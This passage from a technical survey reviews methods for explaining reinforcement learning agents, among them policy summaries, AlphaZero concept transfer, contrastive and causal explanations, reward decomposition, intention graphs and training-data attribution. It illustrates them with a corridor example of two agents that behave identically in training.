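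They used GPT-4 Turbo, which newer language models have long surpassed, so a current model might well make fewer errors. The test would still have a problem, because the experts judged the summaries by what they had seen in short videos. High precision therefore shows that a model and a person interpret similar recordings in similar ways, but both could be wrong about the policy.

### Preferred, but no better for recognising an agent

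Admoni and colleagues also compared SySLLM's summaries with clips from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in a study of 192 people. In the first task, participants watched a two-minute video of one of the door-unlocking agents, then rated both kinds of summary on eight qualities such as clarity and usefulness. They rated the text higher on all eight, and 75.5% preferred it. Participants rated the strength of their preference at 5.97 on average, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is the strongest preference for the text.

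In the second task, each participant saw only one kind of summary, text or clips, and had to decide which of three short videos showed the same agent. Both groups did better than chance, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant for any of the three agents. For the short-sighted agent, participants who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers than those who watched the clips, but not significantly more accurate.

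Participants' comments suggest why they liked the text. One wrote that the agent sometimes seemed to turn corners at random in the video and that the summary explained why. But the language model had received only observations, actions, rewards and a description of the task, so any reason it gave was its own interpretation. A fluent reason can make readers more confident even if it is wrong. The text may also have been more informative in ways that the participants' task didn't measure, since three very different agents are fairly easy to tell apart.

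### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A harder test of a strategy explanation is whether people can use it to do something they couldn't do before. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) had already found that many human chess concepts correspond to patterns inside the network, even though it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lack.

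They represented a concept as a set of weights on the activity of the network's neurons, and found and filtered the concepts as follows:

1. They selected positions from AlphaZero's games in which a stronger and a slightly weaker version of the program preferred different moves. Any concept behind the difference was probably one that AlphaZero had learned late.
2. In each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with worse ones from its search. They looked for weights, most of them zero, that gave the chosen continuation a higher weighted sum than the others at every step.
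3. They collected further positions in which the same weights favoured the chosen continuation. These served as examples of the concept.
4. They trained an early version of AlphaZero on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. At the start, this student agreed with the final version's best move in fewer than 20% of the positions. The requirement that a concept be teachable in this way eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
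5. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its weights better than patterns from human games did. This eliminated 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a three-phase study. Each first solved chess puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

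| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first sent the bishop elsewhere, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed the opponent's king, which later allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not advanced.

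An exact mapping from positions to moves would include the bishop's detour but wouldn't connect it to related ideas in other positions. The grandmasters learned this connection from a group of examples, without a name or description of the concept. Schut and colleagues found these concepts hard to put into words, and they describe one only roughly, as a way of manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. An explanation of strategy can therefore be useful without being put into words, although the examples may work only for people who already know a lot about chess.

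The evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is suggestive but not strong. Four people took part, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Seeing AlphaZero's moves may have encouraged them to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though Schut and colleagues think this less likely for players who routinely look for such moves. They controlled for general learning with the early version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster studied random positions for comparison.

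The method also misses concepts that a single weighted sum can't represent, and it searches for one concept behind each plan even though a plan may combine several. Most candidate concepts failed the teaching test, so those that passed are only a small selection of what AlphaZero uses and don't summarize how it plays.

### The same summary for agents A and B

If the recordings come from training, agents A and B get the same description from every method that summarises behaviour. Their Q-values match on all four training observations, so HIGHLIGHTS selects the same clips. They move between cells in the same way, so they have the same strategic states, and every formula true of one agent's episodes is true of the other's. SySLLM would receive identical captions for both, so any difference in the wording of its summaries would be due to chance.

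The language model would probably write that the agent goes to the coin, since the task description mentions the coin and every episode ends there. That description is right for agent B but wrong for agent A. Recording 50,000 training episodes instead of 50 wouldn't correct the error, because the coin would be in cell 4 in all of them.

Some methods look beyond the states an agent normally visits. Luss and colleagues include every state within a certain number of moves, whether or not the agent would make those moves. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* presents a method that randomly changes some of an agent's actions and builds a simple causal model of how the changes affect its total reward. These methods can reveal how an agent recovers from a wrong turn. But no sequence of moves in the corridor changes the coin's position, so these methods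 can't distinguish the two agents either.

Amitai and Amir point out that the same states may be important for two good agents, and that the agents may act alike there, so their HIGHLIGHTS clips will look similar even if they behave differently elsewhere. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, runs one agent and checks what the other would have done in each state. When the two differ, it lets the second agent continue for a few steps, records the result and returns to the point where they split. It then repeats this with the agents' roles swapped and shows the disagreements that led to the most different outcomes. In user studies, people were better at identifying the better agent with these clips than with HIGHLIGHTS, and about as good at describing how the agents differed.

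DISAGREEMENTS would find nothing in the training corridor, because agents A and B never disagree there. If the coin were in cell 1 and the agents started in cell 3, DISAGREEMENTS would find a disagreement at the first step. Captions from such an episode would also show agent A walking away from the coin, and SySLLM could include this behavior in its summary.

HIGHLIGHTS might still fail to single out agent A's mistake, because it measures a state's importance with the agent's own estimates. Agent B's gap in cell 3 would be 0.9, so the algorithm would treat the state as very important. Agent A's estimates don't account for the coin, so its gap would still be 0.19, as in training.

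Researchers can use exact trees to choose which situations to record and summarise when a policy is small. For a policy as large as the CoinRun agent's, they first have to think of the situations themselves, such as levels where the coin has been moved.

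## Answering why-questions

A summary of an agent's strategy covers many situations, but people often want the reason for a single action. Suppose agent A is in cell 1, the coin is in cell 0, and the agent moves right. Suppose also that it learned from a reward of 1 for the exit and 0.8 for the coin, which is one of the rewards that fit its policy. The question "why did it move right rather than left?" then has at least five correct answers:

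| Kind of answer | Answer for agent A | What it needs beyond the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | It moves right on every observation. | Nothing |
| Consequences | Moving right leads to the exit in three moves, and moving left leads to the coin in one. | A model of the environment |
| Reward | From here, the exit is worth 0.81 and the coin 0.8. | The reward, split into types |
| Causal chain | Moving right brings the agent closer to the exit, and reaching the exit earns a reward. | A graph of causes and effects |
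| Intention | It is on its way to the exit. | Recordings and a list of possible aims |

A decision tree can provide only the conditions.

### Conditions from a tree

PolicyExplainer, an interactive system from *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021), fits a tree to the policy's actions in a list of states. The tree can grow as large as it needs to, so its fidelity on those states is at least 99%. The system uses it to answer three types of question:

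- For "why this action?", it follows the current state's path through the tree and lists the conditions along it.
- For "why not that action?", it finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the other action, and shows the conditions for both.
- For "when does it take this action?", it lists the conditions for the three leaves that cover the most states with that action.

In the corridor, the second type of answer works well for agent B. When the agent is in cell 3 and the coin is in cell 4, the most similar state in which it moves left has the coin in cell 2. In the tree from CUSTARD, the two paths differ only in the coin's position. But agent A never moves left, so it has no such state to compare. The answer can also depend on units, because PolicyExplainer measures similarity as the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. Measuring one input in centimetres instead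 of metres could change which state is closest.

Mishra and colleagues illustrate the system with a robot that collects two boxes. It has room for both but always delivers one before fetching the other. An imaginary user asks why the robot, already carrying one box, moves east from the second box's cell instead of picking that box up. The user learns from the answers that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing. The user can now predict the robot's behaviour, and Mishra and colleagues write that the user understands it, but the user still doesn't know what would be wrong with carrying two boxes.

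The interface also displays Q-values, and picking up the second box has a slightly lower value than moving east. This is closer to a reason, although it doesn't show what the robot would lose or whether the estimate is correct. Ten computer science students found PolicyExplainer's diagrams much easier to understand than a text version of such rules, and some gave up on the text. They rated the explanations but didn't have to use them to predict anything.

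### Consequences of the alternative

People who ask "why not?" often have a whole course of action in mind. In *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018), an agent crosses a grid that contains a forest, traps and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it hits a wall and then up. The method compares the two routes as follows:

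1. It creates a second policy for the user's alternative by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values. The bonus is just large enough to make the agent prefer the actions the user mentioned. It fades with distance from the current state, so the agent gradually returns to its own policy.
2. It simulates both policies for a fixed number of steps, using a model that gives the probability of each next state. If no such model exists, one can train it alongside the agent.
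3. Small classifiers translate the simulated states and actions into terms the user knows, such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap".
4. The explanation lists the outcomes that occur only under the agent's own policy. A longer version adds those that occur only under the alternative.

Someone has to decide how quickly the bonus fades, and that choice can change the answer. Suppose agent A is in cell 3, the coin is in cell 0, and a user asks why the agent doesn't go left. If the bonus fades slowly, the simulated agent walks to the coin, and the explanation contrasts the coin with the exit. If the bonus disappears after one step, the simulated agent turns round and reaches the exit anyway, so the two outcomes in the explanation are the same.

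The simplest version of the method follows only the most probable next state at each step, which can hide the risk that makes an alternative bad. If each of five steps past a trap has a 10% chance of ending in it, the agent falls in 41% of the time. But falling in is never the most probable next state, so the explanation would leave out the trap. Even a correct simulation leaves out mistaken expectations like the blackjack player's, which a belief map can record.

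Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for the grid and asked which helped more. Participants tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole policy and gave plenty of information. This pilot survey measured only preferences, and the researchers add that explanations of a single move may have seemed trivial because the best next move was usually obvious in such a simple grid.

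More recent work has extended this approach. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for changes to a sequence of actions, including continuous ones, that would have led to a better outcome. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervising a collision-avoidance system for ships found it useful to compare the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative, and the comparison made the proposal easier for one participant to accept. Easier acceptance helps only if the proposal is good, so acceptance alone is weak evidence of understanding.

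*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studies agents that programmers build with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The typical contrastive explanation stayed the same length as the full explanations grew, and participants reported more trust and better understanding with contrastive explanations. The paper warns that the alternative used for contrast has to match what the user expected, and suggests letting the user state that alternative. Research on learned policies is less advanced. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have applied counterfactual explanations in reinforcement learning only to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

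### Splitting Q-values by type of reward

A Q-value shows how strongly an agent prefers an action but not what it stands to gain or lose. Reward decomposition gives each type of reward its own Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the largest sum:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

For agent A in cell 1, with the coin in cell 0, the parts are:

| Type of reward | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
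| Coin | 0.8 | 0 |
| Exit | 0 | 0.81 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.81 |

The agent gives up the coin for an exit worth barely more. If it had learned from a reward for the exit alone, the coin's row would contain only zeros, but the agent would still move right. The parts therefore distinguish an agent that assigns the coin slightly less value than the exit from one that assigns it none, although both have the same policy. They also show how close a decision was. If each move also gave a reward of −0.01, the totals would be 0.79 for left and 0.783 for right, so moving left would be best.

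*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that the parts add up to the overall Q-value if they all measure returns under the same policy. If each part instead measured the most reward of one type that the agent could earn, the total could be too high. In the corridor, for example, the sum could include the rewards for both the coin and the exit, although reaching either one ends the episode.

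Designers have to choose the types of reward and train the agent with them. If a policy has already been trained without them, one can still run the agent and add up each type of reward separately, but the agent didn't use those totals to choose its actions.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on 124 people with no training in AI. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly had to choose one of four objects to attack. It learned from six types of reward, including ones based on damage to enemy and friendly forts. Participants saw bars showing its Q-values, saliency maps showing what it responded to, both, or neither. Those who saw both described the agent's decision-making significantly better than those who saw neither.

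The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. It seemed to attack its own side only when it had no other choice, yet the bars showed that it predicted heavy losses from friendly damage for many attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues traced this to training, when the agent sometimes took random actions to explore. Its estimates included the damage from such actions, even though it no longer took them after training. Only eight participants noticed the problem, and all of them had seen the bars.

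This example supports using reward decomposition to find out what an agent expects, but also shows that the expectation may be wrong. Good play doesn't prove that the bars are accurate, because an error that affects all actions equally doesn't change which total is largest. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits the parts by time step, which shows when the agent expects each reward. For agent A, the coin's 0.8 would come with the first move and the exit's 0.81 with the third.

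### Causal chains

Neither a Q-value nor its parts show how an action brings about a reward. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, use a causal model for this. It consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and equations that calculate each effect. They applied it to an agent with four actions in a simplified version of StarCraft II:

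1. A person draws the graph and labels its arrows with actions. Building a supply depot, for instance, increases the number of depots. This affects how many units the agent has, and so how many enemy units and buildings it destroys.
2. During training, a program records what changes after each action and fits the equations to these records.
3. To answer "why?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward. It reports the start and end of the chain and leaves out the middle, since a full chain could overwhelm the reader.
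4. To answer "why not?", it calculates the conditions under which the other action would have been best, and reports how they differ from the actual ones.

In one example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent has one depot, and according to the model it would choose barracks if it had three. The answer is that having more depots serves the agent's goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. Madumal and colleagues argue that the policy alone can't provide such answers, because they refer to situations that never happened.

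They then tested 120 people, who watched the agent, asked questions about its actions and predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one. Participants averaged 10.90 points out of 16 with causal explanations, 8.97 with explanations that named only the relevant variables, and 8.53 with no explanations. Answering "I don't know" every time would score 8, so the last two groups had learned very little. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

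The main weakness is that the goal in each answer comes from the graph. If the graph ends in the training reward, the method will give that reward as the goal, whatever the agent learned. Suppose someone draws a corridor graph in which moving right changes the agent's position and the position determines whether it gets the coin. The method would explain each of agent A's moves as a step towards the coin, even when the agent was walking away from it.

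*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the related objection that the equations describe the environment, so they show why an action would be good but not why the agent chose it. The paper therefore fits a small surrogate tree to the agent and uses only the tree conditions that also appear in the causal chain.

The answer also includes the agent's next step. The researchers had collected 240 explanations of StarCraft II agents from ordinary people, who often mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which one event enables a second and the second causes a third, as when a storm leaves water that later freezes and the ice causes an accident. To find such chains, the researchers train a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, to predict the action that the current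 one will enable. An answer might be that the agent trains a marine because it has fewer than the ideal 18 units and needs more to attack.

Ninety people tried this method in three scenarios. The table shows how often they chose the correct next action:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal chain | Causal chain and next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying an enemy base | 38% | 50–53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
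| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper gives two figures for causal chains in the first scenario.) The third scenario was the only one in which adding the next step to the causal chain made a significant difference. Participants in that scenario had to choose their own action to help the agent, so knowing what the agent was preparing for may have been especially useful.

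The surrogate tree predicted 97% of the agent's actions in StarCraft II but only 68% for a walking robot, so its conditions are less reliable for the robot. Both methods also need someone to draw the graph. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns the graph from data instead, and experts who tried it found it useful for interpreting an agent's strategy. It has trouble with hundreds of variables, and a learned graph may contain wrong arrows that a person would have left out.

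### Intentions inferred from recordings

Intention-aware policy graphs, the method of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, require neither the agent's reward nor access to its network. They use recordings of its behaviour and a list of things it might want. The main tests use Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a kitchen, cook onion soup and serve it. The method has five steps:

1. Observers record the agent, in this case for 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps.
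2. Someone chooses predicates, which are simple statements that are true or false of a state, such as "the agent is holding an onion" or "the pot is empty". All states with the same true predicates count as one.
3. A program counts how often the agent takes each action in each of these simplified states, and which state follows. The result is a graph with a probability on every arrow.
4. Someone proposes desires. Each desire d consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil it there. The desire to serve soup, for example, applies when the agent is holding soup and facing the serving area, and the action is to hand it over.
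5. The program calculates the strength of each intention in every state. This is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

The sum covers every path from s to a state where the desire applies, and a_d is the action that fulfils the desire. The program works backwards from those states and stops when the amounts become negligible, usually below 0.0001.

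The user also sets a commitment threshold C, because a probability as low as 0.05 hardly counts as an intention. The method attributes an intention to the agent only in states where I_d(s) is at least C. A higher threshold makes the explanations more reliable but leaves more of the behaviour unexplained.

Suppose an agent in the corridor decides each move by tossing a fair coin. The coin it can collect is in cell 0 and the exit is in cell 4. The desire is to take the coin, which the agent fulfils by moving left from cell 1. From cell 2, it will reach the coin before the exit half of the time, so the strength of the intention there is 0.5. From cell 1 it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and from cell 3 it is 0.25. If the agent starts equally often in each of these cells, it makes 30% of its moves from cell 1, 40% from cell 2 and 30% from cell 3. The threshold then has the following effect:

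| Threshold | Cells with an intention | Share of moves explained | Intentions fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 30% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 1 and 2 | 70% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 1, 2 and 3 | 100% | 50% |

These figures look respectable for an agent that has no aim at all.

The graph can answer three questions about a state. "What do you intend to do?" returns every desire whose intention reaches the threshold. "How?" returns a likely route, found by moving at each step to the next state with the strongest intention. To answer "why this action?", the program calculates how much the action is expected to strengthen an intention:

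Σ P(s′ | a, s) × I_d(s′) − I_d(s)

The sum covers every state s′ that may follow. If the result is positive, the explanation is that the action furthers the intention. Otherwise, if the action has some chance of strengthening the intention, it may be a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket. If neither applies to any attributed desire, the method classes the action as unintentional. When the coin-tossing agent steps left from cell 2, the intention rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the explanation would be that it moved left to get the coin.

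In one kitchen state, an agent holding a dish had an intention to serve soup, with a strength of 0.82. It planned to fill the dish from the pot, go right, go down and hand over the soup. Filling the dish strengthened the intention by only 0.01, because the agent was already very likely to fill it. This explanation is reasonable, but it shows that an action can be important even if it barely strengthens the intention.

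With a threshold of 0.5, the best result came from an agent that had intentions 77% of the time and fulfilled 91% of them. In another kitchen, agents that specialised in delivering soup had an intention only about 15% of the time, because they seemed idle for most of the game. Two agents had no access to the pot or the serving area, so none of the proposed desires could explain what they did. A random agent also appeared to fulfil its intentions reliably, but it had them less than 0.1% of the time. In the kitchen, the random agent could therefore be identified by how little of its behaviour was explained. This wouldn't work in the small corridor, so comparing agents with random behaviour is a sensible precaution.

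Gaps in the explanations can be informative too. In one run, an agent had no intention for about 80 steps. Both pots contained soup, and its partner, which had the plates, kept putting onions on the counter between them. Later, the agent stood by the serving area with soup in its hands but kept turning and trying to pick up an onion. The graph did not contain this state because the agent had never encountered it in the recordings. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suspect that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear but had not learned what to do when its hands were full.

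The method can test a proposed aim, but it can't decide between aims that the agent always fulfils together. It therefore can't use recordings of the training corridor to distinguish agent A from agent B, and neither can the summaries of behaviour. The graph also can't answer "why not that action?" if the agent never took the action in that state. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that answering this question requires a causal model.

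The choice of predicates can also distort the answers. Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, applied the method to 830 short recordings of a car in city traffic. The data didn't include the colour of traffic lights, so they assumed that every light was red. A car that correctly drives through a green light therefore counts as failing to stop. They also defined unsafe desires, such as ignoring pedestrians. A car fulfils this desire if it drives at medium or high speed with pedestrians ahead and doesn't brake. A car that failed to detect the pedestrians would also fit this definition, even though the name suggests a motive.

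*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines commitment more strictly. It uses a different measure of intention, which must stay above a threshold from some point in a run until the outcome is either certain or impossible. An agent therefore doesn't count as committed to an outcome that would have happened whatever it did. Applying this definition requires knowing the best and worst chances of reaching the outcome under any available policy, which recordings of a single agent don't provide.

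## Explaining how a behaviour was learned

Different training histories can produce the same policy, so explaining how agent A came to prefer the exit to the coin requires a record of its training. Training-data attribution estimates which experiences in that record caused a learned behaviour. The usual test is whether the agent would still behave that way if it had trained without a particular experience.

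In most machine learning, this test has a clear meaning, even if running it takes a lot of computation. A program that learns to recognise spiders, for example, trains on a fixed collection of pictures, so deleting one leaves the others unchanged. But a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting. Without one of its experiences, it might have acted differently afterwards, which would have changed the data it collected from then on.

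### Replay and retraining

Suppose the coin is in cell 2 and an agent starts every episode in cell 3. Both Q-values start at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and the agent moves right when the two values are equal. In the first episode it happens to explore by moving left, which earns 1 and raises the Q-value of "left" to 0.5. From then on it always moves left, and after ten episodes that Q-value is 0.999.

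There are two ways to work out what the first episode contributed:

- **Replay** keeps the log as it is, skips the first update and applies the other nine. The Q-value of "left" ends at 0.998 and the agent still moves left, so the first episode seems to have made almost no difference.
- **Retraining** skips the first update and lets the agent continue by itself. The Q-values are still equal in the second episode, so the agent moves right and reaches the exit with nothing. Unless it explores again, the same thing happens in every later episode, and it never finds the coin.

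Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, gives a formula for the gap between the two. If an experience counts for slightly more or less than it did, its influence on the final result is

influence under retraining = average influence under replay + Σ (change in the probability of c) × (result of c)

The sum is over every way c that training could have continued. It is zero if the agent's behaviour does not affect its later data, as when it trains on a fixed set of pictures.

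Replays alone can't determine the missing term. Rege proves this with a learner that has two experiences. The second is a 0 or a 1, which becomes the final result. In normal training, 0 and 1 are equally likely. When the learner is retrained with more weight on the first experience, a 1 becomes more likely in one environment and less likely in another, so the first experience has a positive influence in one and a negative influence in the other. Replay shows no influence in either environment, because the logged 0 or 1 stays the same.

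Replay can even get the sign of an influence wrong. In another of Rege's examples, a learner chooses twice between two slot machines. It starts with a 25% chance of choosing the better machine, chooses it, wins, and raises that chance to 50%. Suppose the better machine always pays, the other pays 95% of the time, and the learning rate for the second choice is 1.5. According to Rege's formulas, the first win's influence on the final chance of choosing the better machine is then −0.017 under replay and +0.225 under retraining. The replay figure is negative because the learner divides each reward by the probability of the choice that earned it, so the more likely it already is to choose the better machine, the less it learns from another win there. Retraining also takes into account that the first win makes the learner more likely to choose the better machine the second time.

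The gap isn't always this large. Rege proves that it shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the learner keeps a reasonable chance of taking either action. Logs can also be enough if the agent affects its later data only through its actions and the probabilities of those actions are known. One can then give more weight to the logged continuations that the altered agent would have been more likely to produce, but the original agent must have had some chance of producing them. The corridor agent never moved right after its first episode, so no reweighting of its log could show what would have happened if it had. The calculation also needs the probabilities of all the possible logs, and a training run produces only one log.

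### Replaying a driving agent's log

D'BEAST, the method of Irfan and colleagues, uses replay, which is exact for their agent. The agent drives a 232-metre loop in the CARLA simulator, with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Every 0.2 seconds, it chooses one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. Seven coarse features, such as speed and position in the lane, describe its situation, and a table, rather than a neural network, holds a Q-value for each action in each situation.

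The log contains every update to the table, including the situation, action, reward, next situation and learning rate. A computer can therefore repeat all the updates from the same initial table and reach exactly the same final table. It can also repeat them with changes. Irfan and colleagues call an experience bad if it involved a safety event, such as leaving the road (a penalty of 100) or touching the edge of the lane (a penalty of 1). They compared three versions of the agent, one with every experience kept, one with the bad experiences omitted, and one with the bad experiences kept but their penalties removed.

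The agent had learned in six stages, each starting from the table that the previous stage produced. The researchers altered one stage at a time and counted how many of 40 new starting positions led to the goal:

| Stage | All kept | Bad experiences omitted | Penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
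| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing the penalties did more damage than omitting the experiences. Without its penalty, a dangerous action still gets credit for the progress it made, so it can look like the best choice. Omitting the experience can instead leave the action with a starting value that is too favourable. In a small cliff-walking test problem, the step over the edge kept its initial value of 0 instead of falling to −109.17, and the agent kept walking off the cliff until time ran out.

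The zeros for the full task are weak evidence about which experiences mattered. The bad experiences made up 75,614 of the stage's 344,627 updates, and Irfan and colleagues didn't test omitting equally many ordinary updates. Many decisions were also close to ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best actions, so small changes to the table could affect them.

### The road departure in episode 435

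Explanations of single decisions are more informative because producing them changes very little of the log. Each one explains why the agent chose one action rather than another, where the other action comes from an altered version of the agent that failed. Irfan and colleagues took each case in which the full version reached the goal and an altered version didn't. From the altered version's last ten decisions, they chose the latest one at which the full version would have acted differently. They then searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that changed the full version's choice when omitted or stripped of its penalties.

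This produced 47 distinct decisions. For each decision, the search found a group of experiences that changed the agent's choice, and in 46 cases the agent switched to the foil. The median group contained one experience.

In the example where the agent braked and steered left, leaving the road in episode 435 had lowered the value of driving straight on from 41.65 to 32.53. The replays show how much of the agent's preference depended on that experience and how much on its penalty:

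| Treatment of the experience | Q-value of braking left minus Q-value of driving straight |
|---|---|
| Kept | 6.14 |
| Kept without its penalty | 0.48 |
| Omitted | −1.49 |

The experience shifted the preference by 7.63. The penalty accounts for 5.66 of this, and the remaining 1.97 comes from the rest of the experience, including the end of the episode, which ruled out any further reward. Without the penalty, the agent would still have braked, but by a narrow margin.

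Irfan and colleagues also omitted random bad experiences from elsewhere in the log. As expected, this never changed the decision, because each update changes only one number in the table. In a more demanding test, they omitted ordinary experiences of the foil in the same situation. This changed the choice for 6 of the 26 decisions where such experiences existed, so the bad experiences weren't always the only cause.

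They then checked whether the explained decisions mattered for driving. In nine valid test runs, a failing version drove until the explained decision, and then the full version took over. The full version reached the goal in three runs, but in none after they removed the explaining experiences from its history. In the other six runs, the full version took over when the car was only one to four steps from leaving the road, which was too late to recover.

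Some of the explanations concern situations that the trained agent had little experience with. It passed through the explained situation itself in only 38 of 140 cases. For five of the 47 decisions, it had never tried its chosen action in that situation, and four were exact ties that the order of the actions settled. The researchers also trained each stage only once.

The replay shows that the agent's preference depended on episode 435, given everything else in the log. It doesn't show that the agent would have driven straight on if episode 435 had never happened. With a higher value for driving straight, the agent might have tried it again, left the road in episode 440 and learned the same preference. A rule-based teacher, which intervened in some training episodes, might also have intervened at different times.

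### Retraining without a group of trajectories

A neural network makes attribution harder because each update can change the agent's behaviour in every situation. Irfan and colleagues largely limited their search to experiences from the same place, which one can't do with a neural network. *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) avoids part of the problem by studying offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories without acting. Deleting a trajectory doesn't change the others, so retraining without it has a clear meaning.

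Ideally, they would find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence changes the agent's action. But even 60 trajectories have more than a billion billion subsets, so they work with groups:

1. A network that processes sequences turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and a program groups trajectories with similar lists.
2. The researchers train a new agent without each group, keeping the initial weights and all other settings the same.
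3. For the action they want to explain, they find the retrained agents that choose the most different action.
4. If there are several, they pick the one whose training data changed least overall. The group missing from its data becomes the explanation, and the user sees three trajectories from it.

In a small grid with 60 trajectories, this took ten extra training runs. One explanation for a move to the right included a trajectory that never went near the agent's current cell. Experience in one part of the grid can therefore influence a decision in another, and a search limited to nearby experiences would miss that influence.

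The results are less convincing for Seaquest, the Atari submarine game. Leaving out a group changed 90% to 94% of the agent's actions, compared with 2% to 14% in the grid. If almost any change to the data changes almost every action, a changed action is little evidence of what caused the original one. The choice of explanation then depends heavily on step 4, and the groups that the method chose most often were those whose removal changed the data least. There was no comparison with agents retrained after removing random trajectories, which would have shown how much of the effect was specific to each group.

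Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the work and found that three of its main claims partially held. They couldn't support another claim, that people correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision. Long trajectories are also a problem because they may contain several kinds of behaviour, so Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, attribute actions to shorter segments.

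### Gradient scores within a training round

Agents that learn by acting usually alternate between collecting data and updating their network. In each round of PPO training, the agent collects a fresh batch of experiences and uses it for several updates. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines only how each experience in a batch affected that round. The batch is fixed by the time the updates begin, so the calculation doesn't include its effect on later data.

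They estimate this effect from gradients, which give the direction and rate at which a quantity changes as each of the network's weights changes. For experience i, the score is

I = Σ ∇f · ∇L

Here L is the training objective for that experience, f is the behaviour to be explained, and the sum covers the updates that used the experience. When the behaviour is a single action, f is the logarithm of its probability. The dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. Suppose an experience changes a network's two weights by 0.3 and −0.1, and f rises at rates of 1 and 2 as they increase. The score is then 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. A positive score means the experience made the action more likely.

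Hu and colleagues used these scores to follow how a driving agent learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential experiences were those in which slowing down had gone better than expected or another action had gone worse, regardless of the traffic. Later, they came mostly from times when the agent was close behind another car. By the end of training, most scores were near zero and showed no clear pattern. A plausible interpretation is that the agent first learned to slow down in general and then learned when to do it, a process that the finished policy contains no record of.

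Hu and colleagues tested the scores by removing experiences that seemed to harm the agent's return and repeating the round. This consistently improved performance, and a training method that filters out such experiences needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match standard training. The scores therefore contain useful information about groups of experiences, but these results don't show that a particular experience caused a particular habit, and they acknowledge that the scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies similar scores to language models, again to filter training data.

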